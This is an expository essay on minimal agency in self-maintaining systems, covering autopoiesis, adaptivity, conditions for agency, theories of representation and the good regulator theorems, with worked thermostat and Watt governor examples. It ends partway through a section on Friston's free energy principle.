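# Minimal agency in self-maintaining and self-copying systems, and whether it needs representation

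## What the question is: persisting, reproducing, adapting, acting and representing

Minimal agency is the simplest capacity to act that a physical or computational system can have. It is studied in theoretical biology, the philosophy of cognitive science, and agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents exactly, often in mathematical terms. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, as opposed to a stone rolling downhill. People disagree about cases in between, such as oil droplets that travel across a dish, patterns in a computer simulation that rebuild themselves every few steps, and molecules and programs that copy themselves. Some of these last only because of what they do. Whether that is enough to make them agents is an open question, as is whether they need something inside them that represents the world outside.

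Moreno points out in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* that people use "minimal agency" both for the simplest known agent and for the simplest agent that could exist, whether in a laboratory or at the origin of life. A bacterium may well be the simplest known agent, but it is unlikely to be the simplest possible one because it is the product of a very long evolution.

### Persistence, self-maintenance and self-reproduction

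Persistence is continuing to exist as the same identifiable thing, by whatever means. A gold ring in a drawer persists for centuries without needing any internal process to maintain it.

A self-maintaining system persists because its own activity renews the parts or conditions it needs. A candle flame is an example. Its heat melts the wax, the liquid wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off the heat that melts more wax. If a draught breaks this cycle for a second or two, no flame remains to restart it. Theorists call such a system precarious because its parts or processes would decay if the whole stopped operating.

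In self-reproduction, a system produces more systems of its own kind, as when a yeast cell buds off a daughter cell. Self-reproduction and self-maintenance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A mule keeps itself alive for decades and almost never has offspring. A virus particle multiplies enormously inside a host cell, mostly using the cell's machinery, but does nothing to repair itself outside a cell.

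### Autopoiesis, and what it left out

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela built a theory of life on self-maintenance. They coined the word autopoiesis, roughly "self-production", for this kind of organisation, and set out the theory at length in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980). Their definition, which *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) reprints, describes a network of processes that produces components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct unit in space. In a living cell, enzymes help to make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) simulated a minimal case on a computer in *Autopoiesis*.

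According to Randall Beer in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, most scientific definitions of life list either the ingredients of living things or their typical characteristics, such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. Maturana and Varela instead defined life by a form of organisation. They treated reproduction as secondary, under the heading "Reproduction, a Complication of the Unity", because a thing has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce.

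In a preface to the book, the cybernetician Stafford Beer described an autopoietic system as a homeostat, a device that holds a critical variable within limits. In this case the variable is the system's own organisation. The description is useful but can mislead, because an ordinary regulating device stays intact when switched off. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos argue against reading the theory through the work of W. Ross Ashby, the cybernetician most associated with homeostasis. They insist that autopoiesis involves both self-production and intrinsic instability, so for them a system that only holds steady does not qualify.

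Maturana and Varela also wanted to keep purpose out of their biology. One of their chapters is titled "Dispensability of Teleonomy" (teleonomy is apparent purposiveness), and Stafford Beer took it to mean that observers read purpose into what they see. Varela later changed his mind and, with Andreas Weber, argued that autopoietic systems have purposes of their own. On their view, if a cell exists only by continually making itself, then some things are good for it and others bad.

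Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that autopoiesis cannot explain how a system can do better or worse, because it is all-or-nothing. A cell either has the self-producing organisation or has lost it. A bacterium in rich broth and one an hour from starvation are equally autopoietic. The definition therefore separates existing from not existing, but does not account for illness or for a danger the system could still avoid. A system might withstand many disturbances without any of them affecting what it does next. It would be robust, but nothing would go well or badly from its own point of view until it fell apart.

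Di Paolo's remedy was a further property, adaptivity. A system's viability region is the set of all states of the system and its surroundings in which the system still exists. The system has adaptivity if it can distinguish, in its own operation, a drift towards the edge of that region from a drift away from it, and can slow or reverse a drift towards the edge. An animal that starts to shiver as its temperature falls is responding in this way, whereas one that survives a cold night only because its fur is thick enough is not.

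Shivering is an example of adaptivity, which differs from adaptation by natural selection. Adaptivity belongs to an individual and shows within its lifetime, whereas natural selection adapts a population over generations. For example, if bears with paler coats leave more cubs, in time most bears will be pale, but no individual bear's coat gets paler when hunting goes badly. Selection usually explains why an animal is able to shiver, but adaptivity does not require an evolutionary history. The first cell, or a newly made synthetic one, could in principle have adaptivity with no ancestors at all.

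There is some dispute over how far this is still Maturana and Varela's theory. Di Paolo's addition belongs to the enactive approach, which explains cognition through the activity by which organisms maintain themselves, and Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) allow that such developments are extensions of the original framework and "perhaps even departures" from it. *Living systems* compares the two approaches and finds that they give different answers on whether biology needs the language of purpose and value. Barrett accepts that adaptivity clarifies the link between how an organism makes itself and how it makes sense of its surroundings, but finds it still ambiguous whether the theory restores real purposes to biology or only explains more cleverly why organisms look as if they had them. An observer can use adaptivity to tell which systems respond to threats, but showing that a system ought to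 respond for its own sake takes a further argument.

### Three conditions for agency

By the 2000s there were many definitions of an agent. Russell and Norvig's standard artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Others define it as something that pursues goals or acts on its own behalf. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that most of these definitions rely on words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which are about as obscure as "agent". They proposed three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

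To meet the condition of individuality, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A gas fails because only its container gives it a shape. A desk, a lamp and a pen that someone calls a workplace also fail, because that person draws the boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that individuality can't always depend on an observer. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must be an individual too, and if that takes another observer, the regress never ends. Some systems must therefore own their identity rather than have it on loan, a phrase they take from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Living cells own theirs by making themselves and their membranes, but they think most robots do not.

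Interactional asymmetry is harder to pin down. The system must be the source of what passes between it and its environment, and the obvious ways of saying so break down. One could ask which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind supply nearly all of it and is still flying somewhere. One could look for statistical signs of which side influences the other, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are, for almost the whole descent, physically alike. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation, and write it like this:

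dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the whole set of conditions under which they affect each other. The two upper lines are symmetrical, since how the agent and the environment each change depends on both. The bottom line introduces an asymmetry, because for some period T the agent's own state changes p, which is part of Q. At the edge of the cliff, the diver's muscles change a body standing on rock into a body in free fall, which gravity then pulls down. The same muscle movements a few metres inland would produce a hop, so what an agent does also depends on the conditions it cannot change. The paper describes this account of asymmetry as incomplete.

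Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. The motion of planets is not normative, because planets cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in the person's own body, so they satisfy asymmetry, but no norm applies to them and nobody counts them as actions. For a cell, the norm comes from precariousness, because the cell will cease to exist unless certain reactions continue at certain rates. An engineer's satisfaction with a machine is also a standard, but it comes from the engineer rather than the machine.

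Barandiaran and colleagues sort five examples in this way:

| System | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
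| Bacterium steering towards food by way of its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the kitten's row, its temperature stays where its body needs it to be, so the outcome meets the kitten's own norm, but its mother is the one acting. No row fails on individuality alone. The paper's explanation is that without an individual, nothing can be the source of an interaction or have a norm of its own.

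The paper then describes a kind of organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network adaptively changes the conditions of its exchange with the environment, where a change counts as adaptive if it contributes to maintaining some of the network's processes. Taken literally, this criterion is more lenient than Di Paolo's adaptivity because it requires a contribution to maintenance but not the detection of danger, though elsewhere the paper describes even very simple organisms as detecting and regulating. The difference hardly matters for a bacterium, but it could determine whether a droplet counts as an agent when its motion happens to bring it fresh fuel.

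On this definition, living systems are agents, at least where conditions call for regulation, but agents need not be alive, because the processes in the definition could be nerve activity or social habits. The definition also doesn't mention representation. The paper's opening recommends the concept of agency partly because it lets researchers discuss behaving systems without first settling what representations or minds are. The case that the three conditions are sufficient rests on intuition, because the authors find it very hard to imagine a system that meets all three and is not an agent. Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tie action to intention, could easily imagine such a system.

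### Accounts on which an agent must model its world

On a rival view, a system must know something about its surroundings to be an agent. The textbook definition already suggests this by including sensors, and some cyberneticians have gone further and claimed that every good regulator contains a model of what it regulates. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that processes information, models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. On their account, the system must also organise the information it gathers, at minimum by sorting its inputs into categories. More complex agents feed their models back into one another, consult stored patterns or simulate what might happen next.

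Barzegar and colleagues note that the 2009 conditions don't require representation, but object that they still rely on notions like perception and action. The objection has some force against the informal statement of the conditions, but less against the definition of the network, which is given in terms of processes, dependence and change in a coupling.

The two accounts also disagree about cases, and each counts some systems as agents that the other may not. A weather station that sorts its readings into types and uses them to decide when to measure next would seem to be an agent for Barzegar and colleagues, but it has no norm of its own and would fail the 2009 test. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno offer, as one of the simplest examples of active self-regulation, a cell that pumps out ions when their concentration inside it rises. The cell changes its exchange with the environment to its own benefit,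 but its internal state triggers the pumping, so it is far from obvious that the cell has gathered information about anything outside.

Barzegar and colleagues use such a thin notion of a model that very simple systems qualify. A system of four electrons can have enough structure, they say, and even a single electron might in principle, if it could categorise its surroundings by its position and spin. They also accept that whether an atom is an agent depends on whether one regards it as a composite or as a single thing. Barandiaran and colleagues would see this as another case of an observer assigning a system its identity. And if modelling only requires sorting inputs, the claim that agents must model their world becomes much easier to grant and correspondingly less informative.

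### What a representation has to do

Whether minimal agency needs representation therefore depends largely on how strictly "representation" is defined. The best-known attempt to set a standard is the philosopher William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Ramsey thinks that cognitive scientists now use the word for almost any inner state that has causes and effects. He asks them for a "job description", an account in mechanical or computational terms of what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation.

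If a biologist says that an organ contains a pump, but explains that it works by soaking up a chemical, the biologist has described a sponge. Similarly, a theorist who says that an inner state represents food, but explains only that food triggers the state and the state triggers movement, has described a relay rather than a representation.

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, breaks the test into three requirements. First, the state must have content, or be about something, and this content must not derive from an outside interpreter. Second, the state must interact causally with other states of the system. The third requirement, which matters most, is that the state's content must be relevant to what the state does, or at least to the best explanation of how the system works.

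Correlating with something is not enough to make a state a representation of it. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a correlated state becomes a representation when the system incorporates it because of the correlation. The firing pin meets this condition too, since gunsmiths install firing pins because they respond to triggers. Influencing behaviour is not enough either, since the pin also sets off the round. Saying that the pin is "about" the trigger explains nothing beyond what the chain of causes already explains.

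A compass represents north mainly because a person reads it, but an organism has no reader inside it. Daniel Dennett posed this problem as a dilemma: a representation needs a user who understands it, but psychologists who place such a user in the head have assumed what they set out to explain. Ramsey thinks that map-like models avoid the dilemma. When a system works out facts about its surroundings by operating on an inner structure that shares the surroundings' layout, the structure works by standing in for those surroundings, and the explanation of the system's success has to mention this.

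Many philosophers look for a further sign of representation, which they call decouplability: the state can occur when the thing it stands for is absent. Otherwise it is hard to see how the state could ever be wrong. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, extends the idea from states that describe the world to states that direct behaviour, as a goal would. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger. A state in the motor areas of a monkey's brain represents grasping, on Ward's account, because it can produce that one outcome through different movements, depending on the object and the position of the hand.

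Sprevak replies that this standard is too strict, because a detector can count as a representation by virtue of its place in a larger system. For example, cells that respond to edges in the visual field stand in for edges when the animal uses them to deal with the world, and the fact that they represent edges helps explain why the animal succeeds. *Representation Re-construed* defends detectors on different grounds, arguing that scientists ascribe representations of this sort only to things they construe as organisms. On that account, a bacterium's receptors would count as representations but the firing pin would not.

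Whether a very simple system has representations depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Adaptivity requires a system to detect that it is in trouble. If detecting is representing, at least in organisms, then an organism with adaptivity has representations more or less by definition. If Ramsey is right, it may have none, and anyone who claims it does has to identify the representing state and say what its content contributes.

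### Four questions to ask of any system

These distinctions yield four questions, and the candle flame can serve as a trial.

1. Does it maintain itself? One looks for parts or processes that would decay if the system stopped, and for activity that renews them. The flame qualifies, though it makes neither its wax nor its wick.

2. Does it adapt? Something in the system has to register the approach of the edge of its viability region and turn the system back. A flame near the end of its wax shrinks because its fuel is failing, and nothing in it responds to the shrinking.

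3. Does it act by a norm of its own? The system must alter the terms of its exchange with its surroundings, and the measure of success must be its own continuation rather than somebody's convenience. A guttering flame fails the person who is reading by it. Its heat does draw in the fresh air that keeps it alight, which might give a generous reader of the 2009 definition pause, but this draught is part of the burning and not a change that the flame makes to it.

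4. Does anything in it represent? Some inner state must stand for something else, the system must use it in that role, and the state must be capable of being wrong. In a flame there is no candidate.

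## A thermostat and a doorstop: whether every regulator has a model

A thermostat controls a room's temperature with a very simple mechanism. If even a thermostat must contain a model of the room, then probably anything that maintains itself in a changing world must contain a model of its surroundings too, including bacteria and perhaps droplets. Cyberneticians have had a theorem since 1970 that, at least according to its title, shows that regulators need models.

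### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". Engineers controlling airport traffic built models because models seemed to help, though another method might have worked as well. Conant and Ashby offered a proof that no other method would work. It follows, they said, that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment, so far as it succeeds in regulating for survival.

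In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. The less the outcomes vary, the better the regulation. They measure variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes spread over more possibilities. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as possible.

All the responses an optimal regulator makes to a given state of the system lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, one could alter the regulator to favour whichever outcome was already more common overall. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. Since the choice among responses to a given state doesn't affect the outcome, one can pick a single response for each state, which makes the regulator's response a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a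 regulator a model because there is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions.

The theorem therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, though "the ones which are not are all unnecessarily complex". Their title omits this restriction. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) credit the mathematician John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing the gap in earlier blog posts.

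A worse problem is that the definition of "model" here is very weak. A regulator that responds the same way to every state still has a mapping from states to responses. A paperweight, for example, keeps a pile of papers in place in every wind. Its response is never random and the outcome never varies, so it meets the definition of a model of the wind. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a heating system that leaves a room at five degrees all winter would score perfectly.

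The theorem may not even have been meant for thermostats. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. A cow has a centre in its brain that generates heat once its blood has cooled. But when cold air blows on the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold air. A household thermostat responds only to the error, as the brain centre does. Conant and Ashby thought this method "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and had the cause-controlled kind in mind for their proof, though they added that much of it would hold for both.

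### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) suggested that the original paper might have the most misleading title and summary in mathematics, then looked for conditions that would make the title true.

The original proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, as if it had perfect information, so it is unsurprising that the response depends on the state. Wentworth instead gives the regulator observations and requires it to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator's response then depends only on the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible state of the system given the observation. If two observations lead to the same probabilities, the regulator responds to them in the same way.

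Wentworth wasn't sure whether this would hold for a regulator that minimises entropy. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves that it does. A mixture of two distributions has at least as much entropy as the weighted average of their entropies, so a regulator can never gain by choosing between actions at random. The post concedes that all the results so far concern behaviour and leave structure open. A regulator might respond exactly as if it had calculated the probabilities, yet consist only of a table of responses. In a comment under the post, one reader objects that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem adds nothing to our understanding of it. The post's author largely agrees, and replies that the set-up is a toy model for thinking about optimisation and wouldn't help improve thermostats.

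Wentworth's final version does describe the regulator's internal structure. The regulator is like a scout who surveys a valley and can carry away only a short note. Later an order arrives, which might be to cross the river, hide, or find water. Because the note must be short but useful for whichever order comes, the scout should leave out anything that no possible order would make relevant.

Like the scout, the regulator in the proof receives some information early and some late, and in between it can keep only a summary of the early information. The late information determines which decision problem, or "game", it faces. A regulator that stores no more than it needs will not distinguish two early observations that warrant the same probabilities about the system, because the best plan for every game is the same after either. It must distinguish observations that warrant different probabilities,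 provided that at least one possible game calls for different play in the two cases. The summary therefore draws exactly the same distinctions as the posterior distribution, which makes it an encoding of that distribution.

This is a model in a much fuller sense, but the result depends on four strong assumptions. The regulator has to decide optimally, information has to arrive in stages, storage has to be scarce enough that the regulator keeps only the minimum, and the possible games have to be varied enough that every difference in the probabilities matters. A thermostat does retain whether its switch is on or off, but it always plays the same game, and the theorem doesn't require it to store more than that game needs. The first and third assumptions are hard to apply to organisms, since few are likely to be exactly optimal or to store the bare minimum.

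### Watt's governor

People who doubt that control needs a model often cite James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

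In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder proposed the governor as a pattern for theories of cognition. He compared it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's device takes none of these steps. Its arms simply obey an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

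Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is a constant for the gearing, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r measures the friction at the hinges. The first term represents the outward push on the arms, the second the pull back down, and the third the damping of their swing. The speed ω depends on the valve, and therefore on θ.

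Van Gelder thought it a mistake, though a natural one, to call the angle of the arms a representation of the engine's speed. He observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough, and that the correlation is poor anyway. When the engine runs steadily and the arms are still, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), which gives one angle for each speed, but whenever the speed changes the arms lag behind it. He considered his deepest argument to be that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

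Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the speed. The governor has three components that work on different principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed can't operate the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Anyone explaining the machine to a beginner would start with this point, whether or not they used the word "representation". The angle lags behind the speed, but a representation can be late or mistaken and still be a representation. Bechtel also sees no reason why a thing cannot stand for something that it helps to control.

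Bechtel seems to be right that neither lag nor mutual influence rules out representation. An army's map is always slightly out of date, and the orders officers give after looking at it change the positions it shows. His argument from use is weaker, because it applies equally well to the firing pin of a gun, which on Ramsey's view represents nothing. If passing something on in a usable form is enough, then nearly every part of a mechanism represents the part before it. Bechtel requires little more than this. He calls the arm angle a very low-level representation and leaves open whether planning and reasoning need representations of a higher kind. So the governor has a representation on the lenient standard and probably lacks one on Ramsey's, and studying the governor further will not show which standard to adopt.

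### When an observer may attribute beliefs

Virgo and colleagues ask when an outside observer can consistently treat a system as if it had beliefs, regardless of its internal workings, rather than looking for a part of it that represents something. Their theorem covers every regulator, including those that perform badly or have poor information. The internal model principle, a related result in control theory, needs extra assumptions.

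They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled deterministic machines that run in discrete time steps. The agent has a set of states X, a function r that gives its action in each state, and a function u that gives its next state from its present state and a sensor reading. The environment has a set of states Y and a function e that takes its present state and the agent's action and gives its next state and a reading. In each step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent changes state in response. The pair (x, y) of agent state and environment state therefore determines the next pair, and so the whole future.

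To speak of regulation, one needs a standard of success. The good set G contains the pairs that count as satisfactory. It might include every pair in which a room is at a comfortable temperature, or every pair in which an animal's own body is. An agent may keep within G from some starting points and not from others, so the definition also uses a regulating set R, which must

- contain at least one pair,
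- be forward-closed, meaning that every pair in R leads to another pair in R, and
- lie entirely inside G.

A system that starts in R stays in R, and therefore in G. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

The observer can now attribute beliefs. For each state x of the agent, the belief map gives the states of the environment that occur together with x in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

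The observer interprets an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). This belief doesn't assign probabilities to those states.

These beliefs would be worthless if they changed in ways that made no sense, so Virgo and colleagues impose a consistency condition. Picture a person who knows that the environment is in some set of states B, takes action a and receives reading s. This person can go through the states in B one by one, work out what each would have led to, and discard those that would have produced a different reading:

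update(B, a, s) = {y′ : for some y in B, e(y, a) = (y′, s)}

The person may also forget some of this and settle for a larger set that includes it. A belief map is consistent if the agent's attributed beliefs always change as this person's would. That is, for every state x and reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The observer attributes goals the same way. In state x, the agent wants the environment to be in φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}. An agent is a good regulator from its own attributed point of view if its beliefs are consistent, it has a non-empty belief in at least one state, and in every state it wants every possibility it allows, so that ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x).

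According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator with sets G and R exactly when it is a good regulator from its attributed point of view, with beliefs ψ and goals φ. The proof is short because R and ψ hold the same information. R is a list of pairs, and ψ is the same list grouped by the agent's state. If y is in ψ(x), then (x, y) is in R, and so is the next pair, because R is forward-closed. The environment's next state is therefore among the possibilities that ψ assigns to the agent's next state, as the consistency condition requires. The same argument in reverse shows that R is forward-closed whenever ψ is consistent. The other two requirements are also equivalent, since R has a member exactly when some belief is non-empty, and R lies inside G exactly when every ψ(x) lies inside φ(x).

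### The thermostat, worked through

Suppose that a room's temperature rises by one degree per step with heating and falls by one degree per step without it. A thermostat reads the new temperature at the end of each step. It switches on if the reading is 19 or lower, switches off if it is 22 or higher, and otherwise stays as it was. Let G contain every pair in which the room is between 19 and 22 degrees.

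| Thermostat now | Room now | Room next, and reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | on |
| on | 21 | 22 | off |
| off | 22 | 21 | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

Each row leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first. The six pairs on the left therefore form a regulating set:

R = {(on, 19), (on, 20), (on, 21), (off, 22), (off, 21), (off, 20)}

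Sorting the list by the state of the thermostat gives the beliefs:

ψ(on) = {19, 20, 21}

ψ(off) = {20, 21, 22}

Suppose the thermostat is on and the next reading is 22. Before the update, the observer attributes to it the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. Heating would take these to 20, 21 and 22, and the reading leaves only 22. The thermostat switches off, and its new attributed belief is {20, 21, 22}, which includes 22, as required. If the reading were 20 instead, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room was at exactly 20, but the thermostat would stay on and the observer would still attribute the belief {19, 20, 21}. With only two states, the thermostat can't retain a precise reading, so the attribution relies heavily on the permission to forget.

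The beliefs an observer ascribes to a thermostat aren't arbitrary. Suppose someone proposes that a thermostat in the on state believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. If the room is at 20, it heats to 21 while the thermostat stays on. The proposal is inconsistent because it doesn't include 21 as a possibility. Virgo and colleagues, following Dennett, hold that the interpretation is the observer's, but the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system.

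The observer still has plenty of freedom. With G as above, R is the only regulating set. If the observer relaxes G to the range from 18 to 23, there are nine regulating sets, and the largest gives ψ(on) = {18, 19, 20, 21, 22} and ψ(off) = {19, 20, 21, 22, 23}. The attributed beliefs have become vaguer, although the thermostat and the room haven't changed.

The same freedom affects whether the thermostat meets the requirement that a representation can be wrong. Suppose somebody briefly opens a window while the thermostat is off, and the room drops to 15 degrees. Under the original reading, the thermostat falsely believes that the room is at 20, 21 or 22. One step later the room is at 14 and the thermostat has switched on, but its belief stays false until the room has warmed to 19. Yet an observer who takes G to run from 14 to 22 can choose a regulating set that includes this cold spell. On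 that reading the thermostat was never mistaken, only less certain, and nothing in the thermostat determines which reading is correct.

### The doorstop, and what the theorem settles

Virgo and colleagues consider a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. It has only one state, receives one unchanging reading and performs one unchanging action. The theorem applies however complicated the environment is, provided that there is a regulating set R. Because the doorstop has only one state, it has only one belief, which is that the world is somewhere in R. Put into words, its reasoning would be that anything in R leads to something in R, so it can keep this belief. The belief is consistent and true, and it never changes.

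They put a detective at the other extreme, who follows up clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. A belief map for the detective would change with every discovery and reflect what the detective knows. The authors explain the difference by how "intertwined" each system is with its environment, meaning how much its success relies on feedback between the two. They offer no measure of this and expect many systems of interest to fall in the middle. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Its two beliefs each contain three temperatures and share two of them, so its state rules out only 22 degrees when it is on and only 19 when it is off.

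The theorem accommodates apparent counterexamples such as Watt's governor by allowing trivial models, but this makes "every good regulator has a model" a much weaker claim than it sounds. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice, and the doorstop shows why. The belief map also cannot explain how a thermostat regulates, because one has to know R before writing down ψ, and knowing R already means knowing that the regulation works. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their models are derived from the dynamics and do not explain them. Ramsey asked what a state's content contributes to how the system works, and on this account it contributes nothing.

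The theorem can't identify agents either. Its definition of a good regulator treats the thermostat and the room almost symmetrically, and with small changes one could swap their roles and make the room the regulator. The room then "believes" that the thermostat is on at 19 degrees and off at 22, and has no belief either way in between. These beliefs are, if anything, more specific than the thermostat's. The thermostat is the agent only because the observer decides to treat it as one. Interactional asymmetry and a norm of the system's own, two of the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency, therefore need a basis other than the theorem.

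According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer chooses where to draw the boundary of the agent, what to regard as its goal, and how to regard it as achieving that goal. They suggest that biology might fix the goal, with G containing all the states in which the system still exists. G would then be what Di Paolo calls the viability region, and the standard of success would no longer depend on the observer's convenience. Since the theorem also applies when an agent regulates itself, everything that reliably keeps itself in existence could then be read as having a model of its environment. They see in this a hint of the enactive idea that meaning arises from self-maintenance. But the observer could still choose the regulating set, and the model could still be as empty as the doorstop's. Whether the reading is worth anything depends on how much the beliefs it attributes to the system vary with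 what happens to it.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove a stronger result about more capable systems. They argue against the hope that artificial agents could become generally competent without learning how their environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had encouraged that hope with the slogan that the world is its own best model.

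Their agent is given a goal and selects each action based on that goal and the history so far. Its policy is the complete rule for making these selections. A goal can be a sequence of conditions to bring about in order, or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or to find an engineer and report the fault. Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The depth n is the length of the longest sequences it can handle. The failure rate δ sets the minimum performance required, which is that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

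The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities stay constant over time. The agent observes the state fully, always has at least two actions available, and never acts at random. Under these conditions, the agent's policy alone is enough to estimate the probability that a given action in one state will lead to another. For small δ and large n, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that fails most of the time must have an accurate model in its policy if it maintains its modest success rate on long enough sequences. However, an imperfect agent need not learn the probabilities of rare events.

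Recovering the model is like learning a bent coin's bias from an expert gambler. One asks the gambler to bet on whether more than ten of a hundred tosses will be heads, or ten or fewer, and then raises the threshold until the gambler changes sides. If the gambler bets well, that threshold is close to the coin's true rate of heads. Richens and colleagues do the same with an agent by giving it either-or goals and noting which alternative it pursues. They also tried the method on trained agents that broke the assumptions, because these agents were good at some goals of a given depth but might fail completely at others. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

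This fails for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the very next state, and it pursues every one of them optimally, no procedure can extract even partial information about the transition probabilities from its policy. They do this by constructing a policy that is optimal whatever the probability in question is. The reason is roughly that an agent choosing for a single step only needs to know which action is more likely to succeed, and that ranking doesn't determine either probability.

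Virgo and colleagues must supply a description of the environment before their belief map can yield any beliefs, whereas Richens and colleagues derive such a description from the agent's policy alone. The observer still decides what counts as a state, an action and a goal, but can't choose the probabilities that the procedure returns. However, their theorem holds for any internal design, so even an enormous table of goals, histories and actions would satisfy it. The theorem therefore shows that the information is present, but not that some inner structure carries it and that the agent uses that structure as a stand-in for the world, which is what Ramsey would want to see.

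The result doesn't apply to a thermostat, even one with a dial. One can set it to many temperatures, but at each setting it does the same thing whether the heater warms the room by one degree per step or by a tenth of a degree, so its responses reveal nothing about the heater. In both Wentworth's theorem and this one, the agent needs a model because it must handle many possible tasks, which are games in Wentworth's theorem and goals in this one. A system that only keeps itself in existence has a single task, and nobody can give it another to see what it would do. If such a system contains a model, neither theorem will show it, and one would have to find the model by examining how the system works.

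## A rock: whether lasting a long time amounts to inference or optimisation

A granite boulder can lie in a field for ten thousand years. It takes in nothing, repairs nothing and cannot switch between behaviours, so it persists without maintaining itself. If even a boulder has beliefs about the field, or pursues some end by staying where it is, then merely existing is enough to have beliefs and ends, and finding them in a bacterium tells us very little about bacteria. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle comes close to implying this about beliefs, and some definitions of optimisation imply something similar about ends.

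### From lasting to inferring

Friston used to argue that living things must minimise a quantity called free energy, because any that didn't would disperse and cease to exist. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) found this somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) extended the claim to every "thing", from quantum particles upwards, that one can distinguish statistically from other things. The argument has four parts.

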